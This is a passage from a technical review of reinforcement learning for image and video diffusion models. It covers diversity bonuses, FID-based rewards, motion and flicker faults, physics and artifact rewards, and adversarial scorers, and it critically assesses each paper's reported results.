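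Liu, Huang and colleagues used both measures to test a bonus for unusual pictures. For each prompt, they group the rollouts by DreamSim distance and add to each picture's score a multiple of

$$\sqrt{N/n_k},$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts and $n_k$ the size of the picture's cluster. If six of eight rollouts show an elephant from the front and two from the side, this term is 1.15 for the front views and 2 for the side views. Their method also keeps the policy closer to the original model during the first four denoising steps. They found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the change in diversity.

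The method was compared with Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty, which was left out because it slowed the gains in quality. FID here measures the distance from the original generator's images.

| Generator and reward | Method | DreamSim distance | FID | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 0.128 | 56.2 | 1.37 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | DiverseGRPO | 0.152 | 43.1 | 1.40 |
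| FLUX, PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 0.138 | 68.7 | 1.35 |
| FLUX, PickScore | DiverseGRPO | 0.158 | 62.5 | 1.40 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | Flow-GRPO | 0.163 | 34.0 | 1.30 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | DiverseGRPO | 0.185 | 29.8 | 1.32 |

DiverseGRPO's pictures were 14% to 19% further apart in DreamSim distance, with no loss in ImageReward, which was not a training reward. The bonus itself uses DreamSim distances, so part of this gain is expected. FID, a more independent check, also improved every time. The table has no DreamSim distance for the original generators, so it doesn't show how much diversity Flow-GRPO removed or what fraction of that DiverseGRPO preserved. Training curves show diversity falling under both methods, but more slowly with the bonus.

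A bonus for rarity can reward badly malformed pictures, because they are unusual and may form their own cluster. The quality score therefore has to penalise them by more than the bonus adds. If the reward model does not detect a malformation, the bonus could make it more common.

A policy can also lose variety across prompts by ignoring requests for different styles or faces. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, built DivGenBench to test for this, with 800 prompts each for identity, artistic style, layout and photographic tone (3,200 in total). Each prompt names the desired attribute, and each group has its own measure of how widely the pictures vary. A policy fails if it renders every requested style with the same glossy look, even if it would score well on an ordinary preference test.

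Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy, D²-Align. They noticed that adding "realistic" to a prompt lowered HPS-v2.1's score for a glossy picture, so they learn a vector that shifts the reward model's representation of any prompt to counteract the model's bias. They then train the generator on the shifted score. In their comparison, other methods ended with either low diversity or low preference, while D²-Align did well on both. However, D²-Align backpropagates through the reward model, whereas two of the main baselines, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, use policy gradients, so the comparison with those two changes the optimiser as well as the reward.

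Existing image generators already tended to repeat faces within a group, so similar faces are not always the result of reinforcement learning. The GRPO survey describes DisCo, a method for pictures of several people, which raised the share of unique faces to 98.6% from a baseline below 50%. To show that training caused near-identical people, one needs samples from the original generator for the same prompts.

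### Rewarding a whole batch

A developer can score a set of pictures together instead of adding a diversity bonus to each picture's score. To promote fairness and diversity, *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) computed a reward on each small batch and used it to update the policy on all the pictures in that batch.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, use FID as the reward. The standard calculation needs 50,000 pictures, which is far too many for every update, and it gives them all the same reward. They avoid both problems by measuring the effect of replacing part of a larger set:

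1. The policy generates a reference set of 5,000 pictures, balanced across categories.
2. It generates 50 new pictures, which replace 50 old ones from the same categories.
3. The negative FID between the updated set and real photographs becomes the reward for all 50 new pictures.
4. The update compares this reward with those of other replacement groups and trains only on the best quarter.

The policy regenerates the reference set every ten training steps. Groups of 50 pictures worked better than groups of 100 or 200, probably because each picture has more influence on the reward of a smaller group.

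SiT is an image generator that takes one of ImageNet's 1,000 object categories instead of a written prompt. After 450 steps of training that optimised FID, its FID had fallen from 8.30 to 5.77. This fall alone shows little about quality, because FID was the training target. The same kind of distance, computed with features from a different network, DINOv2, fell from 230 to 165. That is better evidence that the images became more like real photographs, though both distances compare only the means and covariances of the features.

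For comparison, they trained SiT on ImageReward, which scores each picture separately, until the reward stopped rising. FID rose to 34.26, and the published samples show similar compositions and strange rainbow patterns. This run shows both kinds of repetition, but the rise in FID could also come from a general change of style, since varied but more polished pictures would also differ from ImageNet's ordinary photographs.

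During training on FID, the score kept improving with an SDE sampler but hardly changed with the deterministic sampler that developers normally use. The policy may have learned partly to compensate for errors that the SDE introduces, such as the excess noise that Wang and Yu identified. To avoid the SDE, Li and colleagues also used the same reward to choose how to average eight saved versions of another generator, EDM2, and sampled every picture deterministically. FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52 for the smallest model and from 2.57 to 2.52 for the next size, much smaller gains than with SiT.

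Using this reward for ordinary text-to-image training would require a set of real pictures that represents what users want. ImageNet provides one for its categories, but nobody has thousands of suitable photographs for a prompt about a jellyfish in a space station. If a developer combined many prompts into one set, the FID might look good even if the policy always produced the same picture for a given prompt, because the differences between prompts would supply the variety.

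## Flicker, frozen scenes and implausible motion in video

A video can have faults that a single picture cannot, such as flickering brightness, a shaking camera or a dancer who barely moves. Which fault a policy learns depends on what its reward measures. Rewarding change between frames can favour flicker, while penalising it can favour a still scene. The evidence for still scenes is better, because researchers have measured a loss of movement after training, whereas they mainly warn that training could cause flicker.

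### Why motion is hard to score

A simple measure of motion is the average difference between consecutive frames,

$$D=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{mean}\,\lvert f_{t+1}-f_t\rvert,$$

where $f_t$ is frame number $t$ of a clip with $T$ frames. A rolling ball raises $D$, but so does a still scene that alternates between slightly lighter and slightly darker frames. A shaking camera shifts the whole background and can raise $D$ more than a person walking. Optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the picture has moved, has less trouble with brightness changes but still counts camera shake as motion.

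Learned scorers often process only some of a video's frames. Suppose the brightness alternates from one frame to the next and the scorer samples every eighth frame. Every sampled frame then has the same brightness, so the flicker doesn't affect the score. The scorer also misses a limb that jumps and returns between two sampled frames. Sampling more frames takes more compute and only partly solves the problem, since VideoReward still had trouble recognising shuffled clips when given more frames.

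Human judgments can also favour clips with little movement, because distorted limbs are less likely to appear in them. *PhyMotion* (2026), which proposes a reward for human movement, reports a study in which six annotators compared 1,200 pairs of generated clips. Their judgments of how natural the motion looked had a correlation of −0.149 with Dynamic Degree, the video benchmark VBench's measure of the amount of motion. The correlation is weak, and it may partly reflect differences between the six generators that produced the clips, if some produce both more motion and more errors. A reward model trained on such judgments could still learn to favour clips with less motion.

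### DanceGRPO's video runs

Xue and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo with GRPO, using VideoReward's scores for visual quality and motion quality as rewards. The visual quality score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and the motion quality score from 1.37 to 3.85, which they report as gains of 56% and 181%. These percentages mean little because the zero point of VideoReward's scores is arbitrary, and the absolute gains are almost the same, at 2.52 and 2.48. Since the model was trained on these scores, the gains show that optimisation worked, but not whether the motion looks better.

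Because of these runs, Xue and colleagues also started all the rollouts for a prompt from the same noise. They write that different starting noise always led to reward hacking in video, "including training instability". Instability alone is not hacking, which requires the reward to rise, but different starting noise could plausibly encourage hacking too. It produces clips with different compositions and amounts of movement, so the policy could raise its score by switching to whichever kind of scene VideoReward scores highest. Separate noise was less clearly harmful for images, where Tan and colleagues found a lower HPS but a better match with the prompt.

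### Trading one quality for another

Developers usually reward several qualities of a video at once. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. In the first, a policy raises one score at the expense of another. The paper's examples include a clip that loses visual quality as its motion score improves, and a conflict between motion and agreement with the prompt.

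In their introduction, they warn, as an example, that the policy may produce rapid flicker or camera shake if a developer rewards motion too early or too strongly. They cite only the VBench benchmark for this, and they don't report a run in which flicker grew as a motion score rose.

They did measure a milder trade-off when they trained Wan2.1-1.3B, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, on VideoReward's three scores and tested it on about 1,400 prompts.

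| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | LAION aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Wan2.1-1.3B) | 3.448 | 0.291 | −1.914 | 5.224 |
| DanceGRPO | 3.412 | 0.302 | −1.172 | 5.246 |
| TaRoS (their method) | 3.501 | 0.309 | −0.711 | 5.252 |

DanceGRPO lowered the VideoReward score for visual quality by 0.036 while raising the scores for motion and text alignment. The drop is small, and the LAION score, which was not used as a reward, rose slightly. Text alignment improved far more than motion did, so motion is not the most likely cause of the drop.

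### When scores bunch together

The second failure, which Li and colleagues call reward saturation, occurs when the clips for a prompt all receive nearly the same score. GRPO then turns small, possibly random score differences into full-size advantages. In their DanceGRPO runs with VideoReward, the reward repeatedly rose and collapsed late in training. A larger scorer, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, delayed saturation but did not prevent it.

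With several rewards, the damage depends on whether the developer normalises them before or after adding them. Suppose four clips score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for visual quality and 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 for motion. If the raw scores are added first, the totals are 1.50, 1.31, 1.12 and 0.93, so the best-looking clip has the highest advantage. DanceGRPO's published algorithm normalises each reward separately and then adds the advantages. Visual quality contributes 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and motion contributes the same numbers in reverse order. The advantages cancel, so the policy learns nothing from the group, even though the clips differ greatly in visual quality and hardly at all in motion.

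TaRoS, short for Target-Robust Reward Signaling, sets the weight of each reward separately for every group. For reward $j$, it computes

$$g_j=h(\bar r_j-\tau_j)+\beta\big[S(\mathbf r_j)-S(\mathbf r_{j+1})\big],\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{g_j}}{\sum_\ell e^{g_\ell}}.$$

Here $\bar r_j$ is the group's mean score, $\tau_j$ a threshold, and $h$ a smooth increasing function such as a sigmoid. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the influence of the second term and is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Rewards follow a fixed order, with visual quality first, because Li and colleagues argue that people can judge motion only once the frames are clear. The last reward in the order has no successor, so its second term is just $\beta S(\mathbf r_j)$. $S$ measures how far apart the $G$ scores in a group are:

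$$S(\mathbf r)=\frac{\sqrt G-\lVert\mathbf r\rVert_1/\lVert\mathbf r\rVert_2}{\sqrt G-1}.$$

The numerator contains the sum of the absolute scores divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. $S$ is 0 when all the scores are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. TaRoS multiplies each clip's raw scores by the weights, adds the products and computes ordinary GRPO advantages from the totals.

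The rule doesn't always reduce the weight of a saturated reward. Its first term gives more weight to rewards with high mean scores, which are often close to saturation. $S$ depends on the level of the scores as well as their spread. For example, $S$ is 0.17 for scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 but 0.017 for 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, although GRPO would give both groups the same advantages.

The weights may also change very little. Suppose visual quality has a mean of 0.85 and an $S$ of 0.01, motion has a mean of 0.60 and an $S$ of 0.05, both thresholds are 0.75, and $\beta$ is 0.3. An ordinary sigmoid then gives visual quality a weight of 51% and motion 49%, even though the visual quality scores are closer together. A steeper function would have a stronger effect. Li and colleagues found similar results for thresholds from 0.60 to 0.80 and for $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5, and they regard this as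 a sign of robustness. One would also expect similar results if the weights stayed close to equal.

Some of TaRoS's advantage could therefore come from adding raw scores before normalising them. Li and colleagues describe their DanceGRPO baseline as a direct sum of rewards, so it is unclear whether the baseline normalised each reward first. A run with fixed, equal weights on the raw scores would settle the question.

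### How much TaRoS improves

The main comparison uses VBench, which covers 16 aspects of video quality and agreement with the prompt. All runs started from Wan2.1-1.3B, and the trained ones used 16 clips per prompt for 220 steps.

| Training | Scorer | Quality | Agreement with prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.15 | 65.31 | 79.58 |
| DanceGRPO | VideoReward | 82.81 | 66.06 | 79.46 |
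| DanceGRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82.83 | 66.22 | 79.72 |
| TaRoS | VideoReward | 83.23 | 66.26 | 79.84 |
| TaRoS | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.03 | 67.32 | 79.90 |
| TaRoS | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.66 | 68.15 | 80.56 |

The best TaRoS run gained 0.98 points over the original generator. That is about half the gain from using the original 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, which is ten times the size and scores 81.46. With VideoReward as the scorer, the gain was only 0.26 points. Each setting has only one result, with no estimate of variation between runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

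The total gives quality four times the weight of agreement with the prompt, yet more than half of the 0.98-point gain comes from better agreement. TaRoS gained 0.84 points over DanceGRPO with the same 72-billion-parameter scorer, mostly from quality. DanceGRPO did lower some individual scores. With VideoReward, its aesthetic score fell from 60.9 to 59.0 and its score for spatial relationships from 68.1 to 62.9.

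None of this tests the claim about flicker, because the detailed results for Wan2.1-1.3B include no separate score for flicker or camera shake. Li and colleagues report a flicker score only for HunyuanVideo, where TaRoS raised it from the original generator's 99.12 to 99.43 (higher means steadier), and they don't compare this with DanceGRPO. To test the claim, researchers would have to train with different weights on motion and measure flicker and camera movement at each checkpoint.

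TaRoS had trade-offs too. On the 14-billion-parameter generator, training with Qwen2.5-VL-72B raised the VBench total from 81.46 to 82.09 but lowered the aesthetic score from 65.3 to 60.7. In a user study, 65 people each compared 20 pairs of clips. For motion, they preferred TaRoS to the original Wan in 48% of comparisons and the original in 19%. This is good evidence that training helped, but the study included no DanceGRPO clips, so it doesn't show whether the reweighting helped.

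Li and colleagues also argue that Qwen2.5-VL-72B is less biased than VideoReward. They sorted 2,000 real videos by subject and compared the coefficient of variation of the scores (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which was 55.84 for VideoReward and 3.4 for Qwen. Stable scores across subjects are desirable if the videos are equally good, but a scorer that gave every video the same mark would have a coefficient of zero and be useless for GRPO. The comparison therefore needs a second test of whether Qwen can tell good clips from bad ones on the same subject.

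### Rewards that favour still clips

The clearest evidence of a reward that favours frozen video comes from robotics. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVXploreRL*, train a world model, a video generator that takes a starting frame and a robot's planned actions and shows what would happen. For actions with no real recording to compare against, they score the clip using VJEPA-2, a network that predicts the future as a set of features instead of pixels. The reward is

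$$r(A)=-\big\lVert E(\text{clip})-P(E(f_0),A)\big\rVert_1,$$

where $E$ turns frames into features, $P$ predicts the later features from the starting frame $f_0$ and the actions $A$, and the double bars add up the absolute differences. A clip scores well when its features are close to the prediction.

Wang and colleagues tested this reward before training with it, using 12 versions of each clip. These included the real recording, the world model's own output, noisy and shortened versions, versions that slowed to half speed, and one that repeated the first frame throughout. The real recording never scored highest, though a random pick would have chosen it about 8% of the time. They report that it consistently scored below the frozen version. One plausible reason is that most of a scene doesn't move, so a still clip is already close to the prediction, while a clip with movement can differ from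 it in many places.

Their correction uses a second prediction for a robot that does nothing, written $A_0$:

$$r=r(A)-\lambda\,r(A_0).$$

A frozen clip is close to this second prediction, so $r(A_0)$ is near zero and subtracting it barely changes the score. A clip with movement has a strongly negative $r(A_0)$, so subtracting it raises the score. The table shows how often the real recording ranked first.

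| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recording ranked first | 0% | 11% | 39% | 67% | 82% | 67% |

The drop at $\lambda=1$ suggests that the correction can be too strong. It rewards any difference from a still scene, including differences that don't match the robot's actions.

These figures show which clips the reward scores higher, but the results of actual training were milder. Wang and colleagues trained with DiffusionNFT, which contrasts high-scoring and low-scoring outputs, and used optical flow to compare the movement in generated and real clips. The error was 0.346 before training. After 1,000 steps, it was 0.310 with the correction and 0.328 without it, so the policy evidently did not freeze even without the correction. However, this reward applied to only about 10% of training samples. The rest were scored by comparison with real recordings,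 which would have penalised a still clip.

Rewards for steady video can have the same bias. Wang and colleagues also use eight measures of visual fidelity, five of which penalise changes over time in brightness, structure, phase, colour or edges. A clip that repeats one frame scores perfectly on all five, so using them alone would reward still images. A sixth measure penalises both too little and too much change between frames, which helps offset this bias.

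In *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence*, Ma, Liao and colleagues (2026) list "static mode collapse" among the faults that a single overall score fails to penalise. They describe it as a general tendency of text-to-video models to produce clips that resemble still images, not as a result of reinforcement learning. They train their generator, LingBot-Video, with GRPO on six rewards, two of which counter this tendency. One is a rating of the amount of motion, from 1 to 5, by the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B. The other uses a model's estimate of how fast events unfold to penalise clips that look like slow motion at normal playback speed.

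Using a vision-language model to rate motion should reduce the incentive for flicker and shake, because the model can take account of what is moving. But ratings from 1 to 5 produce many ties. Ma and colleagues normalise each reward separately within its group, so if 15 of 16 clips get a 3 and one gets a 4, that clip's advantage for motion is 3.9. One mistaken rating can therefore have a large effect on the update. They also train without a KL penalty.

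### Scoring human movement in a simulator

Physics-based rewards check whether the events in a clip could happen. *PhyMotion* does this for human bodies in four steps:

1. A trained network reconstructs the person's 3D body and movement from the video.
2. A program transfers the movement to a human model in the physics simulator MuJoCo.
3. Formulas check the joints, contact with the ground and the forces that the movement would require.
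4. The average of the three scores becomes the reward.

The joint score falls when joints turn too fast, bend beyond their limits or let body parts pass through each other. The contact score falls when feet slide, float or sink into the ground, or when the person is out of balance. The force score is

$$F_{\mathrm{dyn}}=\tfrac13\,(s_\tau+s_{\mathrm{GRF}}+s_{\mathrm{met}}),\qquad s_{\mathrm{met}}=\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{W}{10{,}000}\Big).$$

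The terms $s_\tau$ and $s_{\mathrm{GRF}}$ penalise implausibly large joint torques and ground forces. $W$ roughly measures total effort by multiplying each joint's estimated torque by its speed and summing over all joints and the whole clip.

A person who stands still needs no torque in this calculation and gets the maximum force score of 1. The effort term therefore penalises all movement, even if every force is realistic. The penalty would lower the overall reward by only about 0.009 if all 55 joints moved at 1 m/s and accelerated at 5 m/s² throughout a 45-frame clip. But training normalises rewards for each prompt, so even a small difference can influence the policy if it is consistent.

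The experiments used DiffusionNFT to train two fast video generators, Causal Forcing and FastWan. A third run trained Causal Forcing on VideoReward's motion-quality score. In the table, a higher flicker score means steadier video, and VideoPhy is a learned score for physical common sense.

| Generator | Reward | Dynamic Degree | Flicker score | VideoReward motion | VideoPhy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
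| Causal Forcing | None | 0.631 | 0.982 | 1.24 | 4.06 |
| Causal Forcing | VideoReward motion | 0.570 | 0.984 | 1.55 | 4.12 |
| Causal Forcing | PhyMotion | 0.411 | 0.996 | 1.31 | 4.29 |
| FastWan | None | 0.928 | 0.970 | 1.31 | 3.90 |
| FastWan | PhyMotion | 0.420 | 0.993 | 1.32 | 4.39 |

The amount of motion fell by 35% in Causal Forcing and 55% in FastWan, while the other scores in the table improved, so the loss could not be seen from those scores alone. Training on VideoReward's motion score also reduced motion by about 10%, so "motion quality" in a learned scorer doesn't mean more movement.

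Less motion can be an improvement if the original clips were jittery. Three people therefore judged the pace of 500 clips, half from the original Causal Forcing and half from the version trained on the PhyMotion reward. With training, the share that looked too fast or jittery fell from 10% to 4%, and the share that looked too slow rose from 3% to 8%. Counting each clip once, the rise in slow clips has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9 percentage points. About 87% of the clips in each half looked normal.

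The policy does not seem to have avoided difficult actions in general. The vision-language model Gemini judged the requested action complete in 21.5% of clips after training, up from 13.9%. People also preferred the trained model. Its Elo rating, computed from pairwise votes, was 68 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Still, *PhyMotion* shows isolated clips with suppressed movement or a simplified version of a hard action, and attributes the suppressed movement to reward hacking. Overall, the run improved the model, with a modest slowdown as a side effect.

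Training on only one part of the reward did clearer harm. In shorter runs of 120 steps, training Causal Forcing on the contact score alone raised that score from 0.739 to 0.772 but lowered the joint score from 0.927 to 0.911 and the force score from 0.948 to 0.917. The VideoPhy score, which was not used as a reward, fell from 4.06 to 3.74. It also fell when either of the other two parts was the only reward, but rose to 4.12 when all three were weighted equally. These results are stronger evidence than the small drop in the TaRoS experiment that improving one quality can worsen others, although they come from a different optimiser and a reward computed from formulas instead of a preference model.

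The reward also depends on the network that reconstructs the body, which can turn a distorted limb into a normal one, so the formulas miss the fault. To measure this risk, the researchers collected 50 clips with severe distortions and 50 without. The reward separated them with an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.732 for VideoReward's motion score. This is reassuring for ordinary generated clips, but a policy trained on the reward could learn to produce the distortions that the reconstruction hides. FastWan shows a slight hint of this. Its joint score rose from 0.908 to 0.982 while a separate VBench score for human anatomy fell from 0.876 to 0.867, though the drop is small enough to be noise.

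The reward covers only the body. A hand can swing plausibly while the racket it holds bends or passes through the arm, and *PhyMotion* lists physically inconsistent handling of objects among its failures. Ma and colleagues use a broader physical reward that includes objects, with a model checking sampled frames for objects that vanish, overlap or move without a cause. A scene where nothing happens would pass these checks, so the reward also checks whether the action in the prompt took place and left the objects where they should be.

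## Changing the reward

When a policy learns a fault because its reward model rewards that fault or fails to penalise it, the direct fix is to change the reward. A revised reward model can rank a fixed set of labelled images more accurately and still fail in training, because the policy soon produces images unlike those in the set. A stronger test is to train a policy against the new reward model and have people judge the results, or at least score them with models that were not used in training.

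### Adding scorers

The simplest repair is to add several scores together, each with a weight $w_k$. The tilt formula shows what this can achieve. For a flawed picture $a$ and a clean picture $b$ with the same prompt, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\big[r_k(a)-r_k(b)\big]\Big).$$

If every scorer scores the flawed picture at least as high as the clean one, no set of positive weights can make the flawed picture rarer relative to the clean one. If one scorer scores it lower, the flawed picture becomes relatively rarer only if that scorer's weighted difference is larger than the total weighted difference from the scorers that score it higher.

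Hong and colleagues print four pairs of pictures that illustrate the problem. HPS scored the flawed picture higher in all four pairs, while Grounding DINO gave both pictures in each pair the same score. ORM tied on three pairs, and for the handbag and toaster it gave the flawed picture 1.0 and the clean one 0.60. Any positively weighted sum of these scores that includes HPS therefore ranks the flawed picture higher in every pair.

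Training results show the same pattern. T2I-R1 combines rewards from HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a visual question-answering model. Trained with all four, the smaller Janus-Pro reached a WISE consistency score of 0.337, the best of its runs without an artifact detector, so the scorers compensated for some of each other's weaknesses. But its EvalAlign faithfulness was 0.769, hardly above the original model's 0.764, so the scorers evidently still shared a weakness in detecting malformed objects.

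A sum of rewards can also fail because one reward dominates it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO on PickScore and text-recognition accuracy together. Accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, as high as in a run trained on accuracy alone, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the original model's 21.70.

Liu and colleagues' survey describes Multi-GRPO, which, like DanceGRPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them. This prevents a scorer from dominating just because its scores are larger. Neither this normalisation nor the reweighting in TaRoS helps with a fault that every scorer misses.

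### A detector for artifacts

ArtifactReward, the score that Hong and colleagues built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's yes-or-no answers about artifacts, supplies the missing information. They tuned the wording of the question on their 200 or so labelled images as follows:

1. They started with "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?"
2. They tested each candidate wording on the labelled images and collected its mistakes.
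3. A language model examined samples of these mistakes and wrote new wordings.
4. They kept the best wordings and repeated the process.

They ranked the wordings by the log-likelihood of the labels,

$$y\log p_{\mathrm{yes}}+(1-y)\log(1-p_{\mathrm{yes}}),$$

where $p_{\mathrm{yes}}$ is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two answers' total and $y$ is 1 for an image with artifacts and 0 otherwise. A flawed image with a "yes" probability of 0.3 contributes −1.20. A wording that raises this probability to 0.8 improves the contribution to −0.22. The wording they publish mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

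Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to five existing rewards and trained Janus-Pro again. The table shows the WISE scores GPT-4o gave with and without ArtifactReward.

| Reward | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetics | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
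| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
| T2I-R1's four rewards | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

Realism rose in all ten comparisons, and consistency with the prompt rose in nine. Aesthetic marks fell by 0.05 to 0.09 whenever HPS was among the rewards and otherwise rose or barely changed. ArtifactReward may have removed the vivid colours that HPS rewards and GPT-4o rates highly. The extra reward may also have diluted the effect of HPS. Dilution can't explain all the results, because realism also rose in the runs without HPS. A run with a lower weight on HPS and no artifact detector would show how much dilution explains.

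Other benchmarks also show a benefit, but its size varies. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the smaller model's faithfulness score on EvalAlign from 0.757 to 0.930. On LMM4LMM, which uses two fine-tuned judges, the same change raised the perception score only from 0.424 to 0.446.

These results come from training against the detector, so they are much stronger evidence than its accuracy of 0.80 on fixed pairs. However, all the judges are models that interpret pictures and text, and they may make some of the same errors as Qwen. ArtifactReward also ranked some flawed pictures above clean ones in the diagnostic test, and longer training could exploit such errors. The instruction to disregard artistic style could make this possible, since a malformed hand may look deliberate in a painting. The published results include no run on ArtifactReward alone, although such a run would be the quickest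 way to find its weaknesses.

### Penalising places instead of whole pictures

A single score for a picture with one badly drawn hand rewards or penalises the hand and the background equally. *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that draws a box around each defect. It also describes BoxFlow-GRPO, a method that lowers the reward inside those boxes.

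The detector's training data came from 112 annotators, who examined about 30,000 pictures from four generators, drew boxes around defects and described them. They distinguished artifacts, such as fused fingers, from misalignments, such as a third cat when the prompt asks for two. Gemini 3 Pro then gave each defect an importance score from 1 to 100. When people rated a sample of 500 boxes on a scale of five severity levels, their ratings were within one level of Gemini's in 97% of cases. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B to produce the boxes, types, descriptions and importance scores from a picture and its prompt.

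BoxFlow-GRPO starts from an ordinary score $R$ for the whole picture, in this case from UnifiedReward-2.0. At position $(h,w)$ in the grid of numbers that represents the picture, the reward is

$$R_D(h,w)=R-0.5\,\sigma_R\,W_{\mathrm{art}}(h,w)-0.05\,\sigma_R\,W_{\mathrm{mis}}(h,w).$$

$\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the ordinary scores in the group. $W_{\mathrm{art}}$ is the highest importance of any artifact box covering that position, divided by 100, and $W_{\mathrm{mis}}$ is the same for misalignments. Misalignment boxes are about ten times as large on average, so they get a tenth of the penalty. The method then computes a separate advantage at each position by comparing the group's eight pictures at that position. Each position can also have its own importance ratio, because the sampler draws the noise at each position independently.

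The penalty is mild. Suppose one picture in a group of eight scores one standard deviation above the group's mean and has an artifact of importance 60, such as a malformed hand, in a place where no other picture has a box. Its reward there drops by $0.3\,\sigma_R$ and the group's mean by an eighth of that, which leaves the picture about $0.74\,\sigma_R$ above the mean. Training still reinforces the artifact, but less strongly than the rest of the picture. If all eight pictures have the same ordinary score, $\sigma_R$ is zero and the detector has no effect.

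The detector's errors also affect the reward. Its F1 score for artifacts, which balances missed boxes against false ones, was 0.263 when a match required at least 50% overlap (intersection divided by union). A second group of human annotators scored only 0.278 against the original labels, so the detector came close to human performance, but people often disagree about where a defect is. The detector reported artifacts in 44% of the test pictures that had none, compared with 23% for the second annotators, so training penalises many regions that have no defect.

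Zhang and colleagues tested the method by training two generators with it. The table gives the results for Qwen-Image after 1,200 steps. The realism score is the probability that a detector of generated images assigns to a picture being real.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen-Image) | 23.03 | 10.90 | 0.843 | 0.230 |
| Flow-GRPO with UnifiedReward-2.0 | 23.62 | 12.65 | 0.868 | 0.177 |
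| DenseFlow-GRPO with ImageDoctor | 23.14 | 11.07 | 0.764 | 0.195 |
| BoxFlow-GRPO | 23.16 | 11.05 | 0.852 | 0.237 |

Flow-GRPO raised the preference scores most and lost the most realism. BoxFlow-GRPO avoided the loss, but its preference scores stayed close to the original model's, so it may simply have changed the policy less. A comparison at the same UnifiedReward score would test this. On FLUX, 500 steps of BoxFlow-GRPO raised HPSv3 from 11.75 to 12.14 and realism from 0.211 to 0.228, while Flow-GRPO lowered realism to 0.149. Zhang and colleagues compared three pairs of penalty weights on the prompts they used for the FLUX results and adopted the pair that did best, so these results may slightly overstate the method's benefit.

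None of these scores counts defects, and the paper's human comparisons test the detector in a separate use, guiding an image editor. It is therefore unknown whether BoxFlow-GRPO makes malformed hands less common. A policy might also avoid the penalty by drawing fewer hands, since the detector would find little to mark in an empty background.

### Updating the scorer during training

A fixed scorer keeps its errors while the policy learns to exploit them. Mao and colleagues' method, Adv-GRPO, updates the scorer as well. It collects high-quality reference pictures, which in their main experiments came from Qwen-Image, with eight per prompt. GRPO trains the policy to raise its score, and the scorer trains to tell the references from the policy's pictures by minimising

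$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\log R(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{policy}}\big[\log(1-R(x))\big].$$

Generative adversarial networks train in the same way. If the references contain picture $x$ with probability $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ and the policy makes it with probability $p_{\mathrm{policy}}(x)$, the best score for it is

$$R^*(x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+p_{\mathrm{policy}}(x)}.$$

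(Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ refers to the reference pictures, not the reference model.) Suppose 10% of the references are glossy but the policy has learned to make 60% of its pictures glossy. If the scorer can distinguish only glossy from plain, its best score is $0.10/0.70=0.14$ for a glossy picture and $0.90/1.30=0.69$ for a plain one. The policy now gains by making fewer glossy pictures. In practice the scorer moves only part of the way toward these scores. With PickScore, Mao and colleagues trained just the last two layers of its image encoder, and only when the policy's average score exceeded that of the references.

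A human evaluation compared Adv-GRPO with Flow-GRPO at nearly the same PickScore (22.78 and 22.82), which is a good design. Adv-GRPO's pictures won 70% of comparisons for image quality. The Adv-GRPO paper's introduction gives this figure for aesthetics instead, and the main text reports 12,000 judgments while an appendix reports 300. A 70% result would be unlikely to occur by chance even with only 100 independent judgments.

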